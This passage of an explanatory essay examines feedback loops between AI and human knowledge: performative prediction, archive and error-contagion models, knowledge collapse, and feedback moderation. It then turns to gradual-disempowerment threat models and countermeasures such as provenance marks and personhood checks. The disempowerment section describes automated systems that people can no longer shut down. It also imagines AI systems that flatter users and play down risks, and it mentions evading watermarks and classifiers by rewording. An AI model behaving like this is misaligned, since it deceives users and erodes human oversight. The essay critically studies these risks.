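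| Value of *θ* | Predicted viewing of crime dramas | Actual viewing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (viewers' own taste) | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| 0.33 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

At the stable point, the predictions match what viewers do. The service could still lower its error by exaggerating its predictions, because this makes viewers' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. The "optimal" point is optimal only in the sense that the error is lowest there. Neither the stable point nor the optimal point matches the 70% that viewers would have chosen by themselves.

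Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity, *γ*, is the least curvature of the error function and measures how firmly a given set of data determines the best model. The smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes with the data or the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value.

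The guarantee disappears if any of these conditions fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. Some loops then never settle. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever a forecast puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise, a forecaster who retrains on each day's traffic will alternate forever between predicting a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam. The theorem does not cover LLMs, because their error functions are not strongly convex.

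A loop that meets the condition can still settle at the worst available setting, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed with a constructed example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a simple numerical version, *θ* lies between −1 and 1, using the model produces the data value *z* = 0.75*θ*, and the error is *θ*²/2 − *θz*. Retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75 each time, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to zero. But once the shift in the data is included, the error is −0.25*θ*², which is lowest at 1 and highest at zero, so retraining moves the model from the best setting to the worst. In this family of examples, that happens whenever *ε* lies between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*.

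As a remedy, Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how different models change the data, then choosing a model with those effects in mind. A company that only retrains on its latest data never learns how a different model would have changed that data.

### An archive that people and LLMs both write

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, apply equations to a shared archive such as Wikipedia. They track its size *K*, its average quality *q*, the skill of the LLM, the skill of the people *H*, and the number of questions people put to the LLM, *Q*. The archive grows at the rate

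*α*<sub>H</sub>*H* + *α*<sub>A</sub>*Qg* − *δK*.

The first term is the material people add, the second is what the LLM adds, and the third is what disappears or goes out of date. The gate *g* is the share of LLM text that moderators admit. It rises with the LLM's accuracy and equals one half when that accuracy is at a chosen threshold. New material moves the archive's quality toward its own, with a larger effect when the archive is small. The LLM learns from the archive and from its users' feedback, and people learn from both the archive and the LLM. Less skilled people ask the LLM more questions.

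Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine combinations of settings and did not derive a formula for the point at which the archive starts to decline. Four of the nine combinations show the main pattern.

| Scenario | Human rate *α*<sub>H</sub> | LLM rate *α*<sub>A</sub> | Gate threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write most of it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Archive and skills grow |
| LLM rate dominates | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Quality and LLM skill fall, human skill stalls |
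| LLM rate dominates, and people learn mainly from the LLM | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Quality and both kinds of skill fall |
| As above, with a stricter gate | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Quality levels off, both kinds of skill rise |

They credit the stricter gate with preventing the collapse in the third row. But the fourth row also has five times the human rate and a lower LLM rate, so the comparison can't show that the gate alone would have been enough.

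The decline also depends on the assumption that LLM text is less accurate than the archive it comes from. An LLM answer's accuracy equals the archive's quality multiplied by a number that rises with the LLM's skill but stays at or below 0.73 in all nine simulations, so adding LLM text always lowers the archive's average quality. But in Yu and colleagues' search experiment, the articles an LLM compiled were correct more often than their source pages. Adding text like that would improve an archive, at least at first.

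Only the equation for the archive's size has been fitted to a real archive over time. Nettasinghe and Zhao used English Wikipedia's monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human coefficient, *α*<sub>H</sub> | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LLM coefficient, *α*<sub>A</sub> | about 0 | 0.96 |
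| Monthly loss rate, *δ* | 0.41% | 0.0001% |

Nobody measured how many of the pages an LLM wrote, so these coefficients don't establish a takeover. Page views stand in for *Q*, so the fit counts any growth that follows readers' visits as the LLM's. The two coefficients also have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. With 40,000 active editors, 8 billion page views and a gate that admits 40% of LLM text (round numbers for illustration), the later coefficients give about 9,000 new pages a month from people and 3,100 from LLMs.

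The drop in the human coefficient may come largely from the change in the fitted loss rate. In an archive of six million pages, a loss of 0.41% a month is about 25,000 pages, and the fitted human contribution before ChatGPT had to offset that loss as well as account for the growth. After ChatGPT, the fitted loss is about six pages a month. Nettasinghe and Zhao also tried a single loss rate for both periods. They report the same pattern and little change in the later coefficients, but they don't give the earlier human coefficient, which is the one most likely to change. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a causal test.

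They set up two more cases, for medical research and open-source software, using figures from other studies. Some of these figures don't measure what they are used to represent. For instance, the quality of human medical writing is set at 0.99 because studies have reported a specificity of about 99% for diagnostic tests, meaning that the tests correctly clear 99% of people who don't have the disease.

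### Errors that pass between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study how errors spread when people learn from each other and from AI, and AI retrains on what people say. They measure each person's "distortion", the distance between that person's beliefs and the truth. A network of a million people would need a million equations, plus one for the AI. But repeated conversation spreads distortion through the network in fixed proportions, and the AI learns only from the average, so two equations are enough in the long run. If *e* is the average distortion among people and *d* is the distortion in the AI's output, then

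- next period's *e* = *me* + *bd*
- next period's *d* = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*e*

Here *h* is the weight of old data when the AI retrains. The other two coefficients are

*m* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*A* and *b* = (1 − *c*)*p*(1 − *f*).

Checking and forgetting remove a share *c* of the distortion each period. AI supplies a share *p* of what people read, and a regulator filters out a share *f* of the AI's distortion. *A* measures how strongly people and platforms amplify what they pass on. Small errors grow without limit if *m* + *b* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The intuition is that if people and AI start out equally distorted, people's distortion in the next period is *m* + *b* times as large. The retraining weight *h* affects only how fast errors grow or shrink.

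Bos and Bosi conclude that a society that relies more on AI needs more filtering, provided errors would die out without AI. Their equations do not support this conclusion. The table is based on the assumption that checking removes 20% of distortion each period.

| AI's share of reading | *m* + *b* without filtering, *A* = 1.1 | Filtering needed | *m* + *b* without filtering, *A* = 1.5 | Filtering needed |
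|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | None | 1.20 | None would be enough |
| 20% | 0.86 | None | 1.12 | Over 75% |
| 30% | 0.86 | None | 1.08 | Over 33% |
| 60% | 0.83 | None | 0.96 | None |

With *A* = 1.1, errors die out at every level of AI use, including none. The minimum filtering given by Bos and Bosi's formula rises with AI use but stays negative, so no filtering is needed. With *A* = 1.5, errors grow without AI, and the need for filtering falls as AI use increases. This is because only conversation between people amplifies errors in these equations. The AI averages its inputs, so replacing conversation with AI makes the system more stable.

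Filtering is more clearly useful in a simpler version of the model, in which the AI makes a constant amount of error and doesn't retrain. Society's distortion then settles at *bd*/(1 − *m*), the same form as the error count in the made-up reference work at the start. With *A* = 1.1 and no filter, it settles at 54% of the AI's own distortion when AI supplies 20% of reading, and at 74% when AI supplies 60%. Filtering out half of the AI's errors halves both figures.

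The network's shape matters less than one might expect. If people talk mostly to others like themselves, errors last longer in each group, but the threshold stays the same. If a few accounts or platforms get most of the attention, their errors dominate in the long run, and a fixed budget for filtering does the most good when spent on them.

Bos and Bosi leave *A*, *c* and *p* as symbols and do not estimate their values. Their equations are approximations that hold when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can indicate that small errors will start to grow but are of little use for describing a society in which errors are already large.

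### When good answers remove the reason to learn

In the contagion equations, people keep the same habits whatever the AI does. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead starts from the concern that people stop learning because the AI's advice is good. It separates general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of a person's own situation. Each kind is more useful when combined with the other. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), an MIT summary of the paper, gives the example of investing well, which requires knowing both how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk one can bear.

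A person who makes the effort to learn something gets an answer and also adds a little to general knowledge, as when someone solves a programming problem and posts the solution. AI that gives personal recommendations supplies the answer without the effort, so the contribution to general knowledge disappears. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge eventually vanishes. Personal advice is still good at that point, but people have lost the general knowledge they need to use it.

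In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reduce the mechanism to one rule. General knowledge *G* loses a share *δ* each period and gains *λ* times people's average effort. A collapse can be sudden if, for example, *λ* = *δ* and effort equals *hG*²/(*G*² + 0.09), where *h* is the most effort people would ever make. (This formula is made up and much simpler than the one in the original paper.) Under this formula, people learn little when shared knowledge is too thin to build on. As AI improves, *h* falls.

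| Maximum effort, *h* | *G* settles at | But goes to zero if it starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0 | any level |

The decline looks gradual until *h* drops below 0.60, when the upper resting point disappears. Restoring effort later helps only if *G* is still above the tipping point. This is why the Stone Center describes a policy that starts with a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild general knowledge, then permanently caps the AI's accuracy. The paper also finds that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and this doesn't require making AI less accurate.

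Whether any of this happens depends on how much people reduce their effort. Kallel and El Louadi express this as an elasticity, the percentage fall in effort for each 1% rise in accuracy, and point out that nobody has estimated it. The elasticity probably varies a lot between fields, since a surgeon, for example, has professional duties that a casual programmer doesn't.

The best evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The fall in posts fits the theory but doesn't show that knowledge fell. Programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, or used the time saved to work on harder problems and publish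 the results. If enough people published such results, the mechanism would fail.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about beliefs more than effort. It suggests that chatbots learn people's existing beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write, until false beliefs become fixed and variety is lost. The researchers tested this in simulations and on records of real conversations with GPT models. In the records, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't establish it, because a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what for. The drop in variety also isn't evidence that the beliefs in the conversations are false.

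### Steering a platform by feedback

A thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature without a long-range forecast, by measuring the temperature and turning the heating up or down. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) treats a social platform in the same way. The moderator measures how harmful the posts are, how active users are, and how much engagement posts receive. The moderator can then do nothing, warn the author, make a post less visible, remove it, or ban the author. After each round, the moderator measures again and adjusts.

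Tessa and colleagues tested six strategies on 10,000 simulated users over 100 time steps. The loss in the table is the sum of the squared distances from the three targets, so a lower loss is better. In the surge, users temporarily became more inclined to post harmful material.

| Strategy | Loss, ordinary conditions | Loss, surge |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Remove every post above a fixed harm score | 0.645 | 1.263 |
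| Adjust the removal threshold to the platform's overall harm | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Match the penalty to each post's harm | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Controller that predicts the effects of each action | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Controller that reacts to present, accumulated and changing error | 0.061 | 0.649 |

The two controllers did best because they used mild actions in preference to bans and so kept more users active. In ordinary conditions, removing posts above a fixed score did worse than no moderation, but only because the three targets were weighted equally. If harm counted double, the loss without moderation would be 0.924 and fixed removal would be better. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing targets and weights is a value judgement; the equations can only be used to work out how to reach a target someone has already chosen.

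A real platform would have to estimate each post's harm with a classifier that makes mistakes, whereas the simulation gives every post a harm score. The platform would also need to know how users respond to each action. Tessa and colleagues took these effects from earlier research. In their simulation, a warning makes a user's later posts 10% less harmful on average, and removing a post makes the user 20% less harmful and 20% less active. Individual responses vary at random, and an action occasionally backfires.

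Spammers study a moderator's rules and change tactics, whereas a heating engineer can assume that a room will warm up tomorrow much as it did today. In the simulation, a ban stops a user permanently, but Michael Smith, who ran up to 10,000 fake listener accounts, could have replaced a banned one the same day. An attacker can also distort the measurement by rewording a harmful post until the classifier gives it a low score. The controller would then record a success even though the harm continued.

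Perdomo and colleagues' theory can include people who adapt to a model, such as loan applicants who change their finances to look more creditworthy. In their simulation, *ε* is larger when such changes are easier to make. LLMs make it easier to reword a post or vary a fake persona, so they probably raise *ε*, and a defence that used to settle after a few rounds of retraining might no longer do so. But the theory also requires that the same model always produce the same data. This fails as soon as attackers discover a new trick, because the same filter then faces different spam.

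### Using the models

These models are most useful for deciding what to measure. In the knowledge-collapse model, the main quantity to measure is effort, and in the contagion model it is amplification between people. A platform could directly measure how sensitive posting is to ranking by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of its ranking system and comparing what they then post. Outside researchers can rarely run this experiment, and none of the models described here includes such a measurement.

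The models can recommend opposite policies. Bos and Bosi want regulators to remove AI errors, which makes AI more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues find that beyond some level, more accuracy leaves society worse off. Both could be right about their own mechanism, so choosing a policy requires measuring which mechanism is stronger in a given field. The models also differ on the effects of updating AI faster. In the contagion equations, faster retraining never turns a stable loop into an unstable one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that pools people's beliefs and feeds them back, and finds that if the system updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves learning. These two results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns whether errors grow and the second whether people learn well, but a regulator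 who read only one could draw the wrong lesson.

All of this also assumes that quality or distortion can be quantified. That is possible for a date or a chemical formula, but not for a list of the best Twitch streamers. An equation could predict that an answer engine's lists would become less varied, but not which streamers would stay on them.

Prediction is much easier when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, so *ε* is zero and the stable point and the optimal point are the same. Each day's weather is also a new outside signal, so even a forecaster who copied other forecasts would soon find out which ones were wrong.

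Election forecasts are harder to assess because people may stay at home if a forecast leads them to expect a large margin. The count shows who won, but not who would have won without the forecast. Similarly, a bank learns whether a customer defaulted at a high interest rate, but that doesn't show whether the customer would have repaid at a lower one. To find out, the bank would have to offer the lower rate to some of the people its model classifies as risky.

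## Whether people lose influence over what circulates

People can still override the loops described so far. Deezer's managers can stop recommending generated songs, ICML's organisers can delete reviews, and raters can keep an AI-written note off X. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI argue that people could gradually lose this power, even if no AI system tried to take it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) contains the best-known argument that people could lose influence, and covers the economy, the state and culture. The earlier essays *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contain important parts of the argument. Applied to what circulates online, it has five steps.

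1. Culture and institutions have served people partly because they needed people as writers, readers and judges.
2. AI can do much of that work instead, usually for less money.
3. Competition favours whoever uses fewer people.
4. Measures such as clicks and profit steer what remains, and they drift away from what people want.
5. By the time people object, they can no longer change course.

### How the argument works

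An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have almost none now. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this dependence on living followers a weak but real guardrail. It did not stop tobacco advertising from flourishing for decades while its audience died early. AI could remove the guardrail altogether, because software can keep producing and spreading a belief whatever happens to the believers. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI can generate and test new versions of an idea faster than a society learns to resist the harmful ones.

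Critch explains the role of competition with a story in which companies adopt software that advises managers and later replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and sell people cheap goods. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to prove any harm, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are getting a good deal. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

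Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate and keep up with the companies, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if someone distracts one of them. On this view, making one company or one AI system safe may not be enough, and governments may also have to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch chose the endings himself, so the stories illustrate his claim but aren't evidence for it.

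Publishers without human editors can come to produce most content through a small growth advantage, if it lasts. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that publishers with human editors start with 90% of all output and grow by 10% a year, while publishers without them grow by 20%. The human-edited share falls to 61% after 20 years and to 10% after 50. By then the human-edited publishers produce over a hundred times as much as they did at the start, so they might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

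Christiano's essay explains why the remaining system might drift toward goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well when someone can measure the results quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. The essay also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and making people feel less uncertain with giving them more knowledge.

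For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. Christiano expects the system to eventually become too complex for that, so people hand the fixing to software that also optimizes a measurable target by trial and error. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a time and the changes will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

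### What the evidence supports so far

Researchers can already check most of these steps, and AI has replaced people more in some than in others. It has clearly taken over much of the writing, producing about half of the new articles in Graphite's sample and about half of the visible notes on X. It has replaced fewer of the final judges. Volunteers still rate the notes, and AAAI's official AI reviews gave no scores.

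AI-generated content has a clear advantage over human work in volume, but a much less clear one in audience. Machine-written articles make up a much smaller share of Google's results than of new articles, and generated songs get few plays on Deezer. Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit is the clearest example of a ranking measure drifting from what people want, since people preferred the unranked selection of political tweets.

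Counting people in each role can also miss a loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible link between individuals' use of LLMs and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. People who work with an LLM may produce work that reflects different values than they would have expressed alone. If these partnerships outcompete people working alone, culture could drift even if a person still signs every article.

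The last step, from a bad trend to a catastrophe, is a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of ever regaining it. This could happen while officials keep their formal authority. Low influence at one moment isn't enough, and no case described earlier meets the standard. Even on Moltbook, the case closest to a system without people, an owner can still switch an agent off.

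In Critch's scenario, companies become impossible to stop because people need the food and goods they produce. This reason is much weaker for online content, because people don't need feeds to survive. A lasting loss of influence would more likely come from people losing the knowledge they need to judge content, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where restoring effort too late doesn't help. It might also come from people no longer wanting anything different.

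Sahoo considers this second possibility the most dangerous. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but culture shapes what they want, so they may experience a harmful change in culture as a change in their own taste. The claim is hard to test because, under Sahoo's theory, people's contentment may be a symptom of the harm. But if feeds had taken full control of people's preferences, the participants in Milli and colleagues' study would have wanted the tweets that the software picked, and many could still distinguish those tweets from the ones they wanted.

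Sahoo proposes tracking the problem with an index that averages four scores from 0 to 1. They measure how much of the content that gets attention comes from people, how much of the selection people do, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. The average can hide a large fall in one score. If the selection score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the other three stay at 0.98, 0.9 and 0.8, the equally weighted index only drops from 0.80 to 0.70. Sahoo would also require a review whenever one score falls by more than a set amount within a year. If that amount were 0.05, the selection score could fall by 0.04 a year, from 0.5 to 0.1 in a decade, without triggering that rule. Detecting the decline would then depend on the framework's separate warning levels.

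### Money and attention still come from people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a blog post, argues that people will control culture as long as they have most of the money. AI may make nearly everything people read and watch, but people will decide what to pay for. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. Competition need not change this, because an owner can let AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits. Exploitative content will harm some people, but others will see them doing badly and copy people who are doing well.

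Music streaming supports this objection, because subscribers rarely choose to play generated songs, no matter how many are uploaded. Demand has less influence over what circulates when people don't choose deliberately. An advertising-funded feed earns money when people linger or reply angrily, as well as when they are satisfied. Someone who buys a running shoe after asking an answer engine for one never sees the pages that determined which brands it named.

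The objection also applies only to people with money. The post accepts this and predicts that power will end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. In what it calls very rough notes, it guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. But for most readers and writers, losing influence over culture to a few hundred rich people would not be much better than losing it to software.

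The post also makes the best case it can for the opposing view, with a scenario in which many companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Users come to prefer these systems and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Those who insist on truthful AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. People have the money at the start, but they spend it on systems that lead them to lose control. This answers the objection only if most people would rather not know about the risks, which nobody has tested on this scale.

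The post adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that by then people could use better AI to help. This is an advantage over a sudden catastrophe, but only if someone measures people's influence before it is lost and people can agree on a response.

### Spreading a falsehood is harder than writing one

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that distribution is the main obstacle for propagandists. They compare this to phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. An LLM can easily write a convincing message, but better prose doesn't get the criminal past mail filters that also check the sender and links, or past browsers that block many of the linked sites. They make an exception for scams with cloned voices, which need only one phone call to a worried parent and don't have to spread.

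*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) adds that most people see little false content, and that a minority who look for it account for most of the consumption. That minority already has more than it can read, so producing more would reach few new readers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the three researchers also doubt that higher quality would help much, since polish can make a message look less authentic. Personalised messages have limited effects because most recipients don't pay attention to them, and AI doesn't supply the data and advertising systems needed to target them. *Generative AI and elections*, by Simon and Altay, later reached a similar conclusion about voting.

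The Pravda network's tiny readership supports the arguments from distribution and demand, but Copilot still cited the network often in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. The auditors chose questions that would bring up Russian claims, so ordinary users would see far fewer such citations. Still, when someone with no particular appetite for propaganda asks a chatbot about laboratories in Armenia, its search can bring them the network's articles, which few people read directly. Chatbots that search the web were new in 2023, and neither argument fully covers them.

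New evidence also bears on the claim about attention. AI systems have since out-argued champion debaters, but the participants were paid to take part.

Even if the objection about false content were entirely correct, much of the argument would still hold, because online articles could all be accurate and still be uniformly cheerful and nearly identical.

### People may pay for human work, or fight for it

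Readers might pay extra for human work, as they do for handmade furniture. Bandcamp is betting on this with its ban on mostly generated music, as are Pinterest and Deezer with their filters. A market for human work would need reliable labels, because people can only pay extra if they know what they are buying, and few listeners in Deezer's survey could pick out the generated songs. The market could also end up like the one for furniture, where a few makers have a comfortable niche and factories supply everyone else.

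Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would offer no meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes changed how they developed. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive, because people react to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened.

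This objection removes the steady growth gap from the publishing example. If readers start to avoid publishers without editors once those publishers dominate, the shares settle above zero. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička claims that the future will branch, with outcomes that nobody can predict from current trends. Christiano had also expected attempts at reform, but thought they would be badly aimed and that any state that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. They therefore disagree about whether opponents can coordinate, and the history of other technologies offers examples on both sides.

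### Provenance marks

Provenance marks are data attached to a file that record where it came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for images and video that lets a camera or editing program sign a file so that viewers can check its source. Curators can use the marks to rank content, but the marks constrain only authors who choose to use them, and attackers can leave them out.

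Narayanan and Kapoor were pessimistic about the standard in 2023, when it had been in development for over four years without meaningful adoption. They cited a study in which provenance information made users question tampered media, as intended, but also made them disbelieve some honest media that lacked it. Some cameras and phones have since adopted the standard. As signed files become more common, honest people whose equipment can't sign files may face more suspicion.

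A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its own output. Anyone who runs an open model can turn off watermarking, and anyone else can have a second model rephrase the text to remove the watermark. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed AI-text detectors, but their criticism is out of date. They cited OpenAI's detector, which missed about three-quarters of machine text, whereas the best detectors in Epoch AI's 2026 test missed hardly any machine text written from a plain prompt.

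Dolezal and colleagues warn that detection may not stay this reliable. They suggest verifying human origin instead and having search and recommendation systems reward it. A camera can provide some of the evidence for a photograph, but text has no equivalent, because a person can copy out a chatbot's answer by hand. A signature on an essay shows who is vouching for it, and the signature's value depends on whether that person has a reputation to lose.

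### Proof of personhood

A personhood check limits each person to one account, or one vote, without necessarily revealing their name. Some systems rely on identity documents, and World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises. The check constrains attackers who need many accounts, and it protects likes, ratings and plays as signals from outside the feedback loop. It does almost nothing to limit machine-written text, since a verified person can post as much of it as they like.

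With such a check in place, Michael Smith would have needed a real person for each of his fake listener accounts, and any of those people might have talked. But each account earned about $95 a month, so he could have paid people $20 a month to borrow their credentials and still made money. The check would make fraud more expensive but not impossible, and it would work best where each fake account earns little.

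Evidence from large networks is scarce, and one related experience is discouraging. Twitter began selling the blue check mark that had identified verified accounts, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame this for the spread of the fake Pentagon image. A badge that anyone can buy helps attackers because readers keep trusting it for a while.

### Payment for crawling

Site owners can also charge the companies whose software reads their pages. Under a system Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, the owner sets a price per page, and a crawler that doesn't pay receives an error message instead of the page. This system constrains curators, meaning answer engines and developers who collect training data. It is meant to keep human authors in business when machines read their pages in place of visitors.

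At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, OpenAI would have paid $3.70 for each visitor it sent back at its peak, when it fetched 3,700 pages per visitor. Google, at 30 pages per visitor, would pay three cents. But a report that cost $200 to research would need 200,000 paid fetches to cover its costs, and a crawler that has stored a page has little reason to fetch it that often. Only publishers with material that developers can't get elsewhere could charge much more.

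There is little public evidence on whether these payments support any human writing. The rule also pays for pages whether or not a person wrote them, so a content farm can charge the same price. The rule might weaken the sources that answer engines rely on. If newspapers charge and propagandists don't, an engine that refuses to pay will encounter more data voids that the Pravda network can fill.

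### The EU's transparency rules

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of AI content generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, as must anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

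The rules constrain authors and the companies that supply their tools. They have been in force too briefly to show results, but experiments give some idea of how readers respond to labels. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought AI or a person had written it. Disclaimers made no difference. Warning people in advance made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's effect. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce it, and only the warning and the correction together removed it completely.

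Labels may be more useful to curators than to readers. Deezer removes labelled songs from its recommendations, so listeners don't have to reason about the label. Similarly, a search engine or a developer could use the EU's machine-readable marks to rank pages or filter training data. This would catch content farms that use commercial tools and leave the marks in place. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that such rules will be enough, because text watermarks are easy to get around.

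Publishers are exempt from the duty to label an AI-written article if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to keep editors, but how much it achieves will depend on what regulators accept as a review. An editor who approves 300 articles in an eight-hour day spends an average of 96 seconds on each, and readers can't tell those articles from ones an editor checked carefully.
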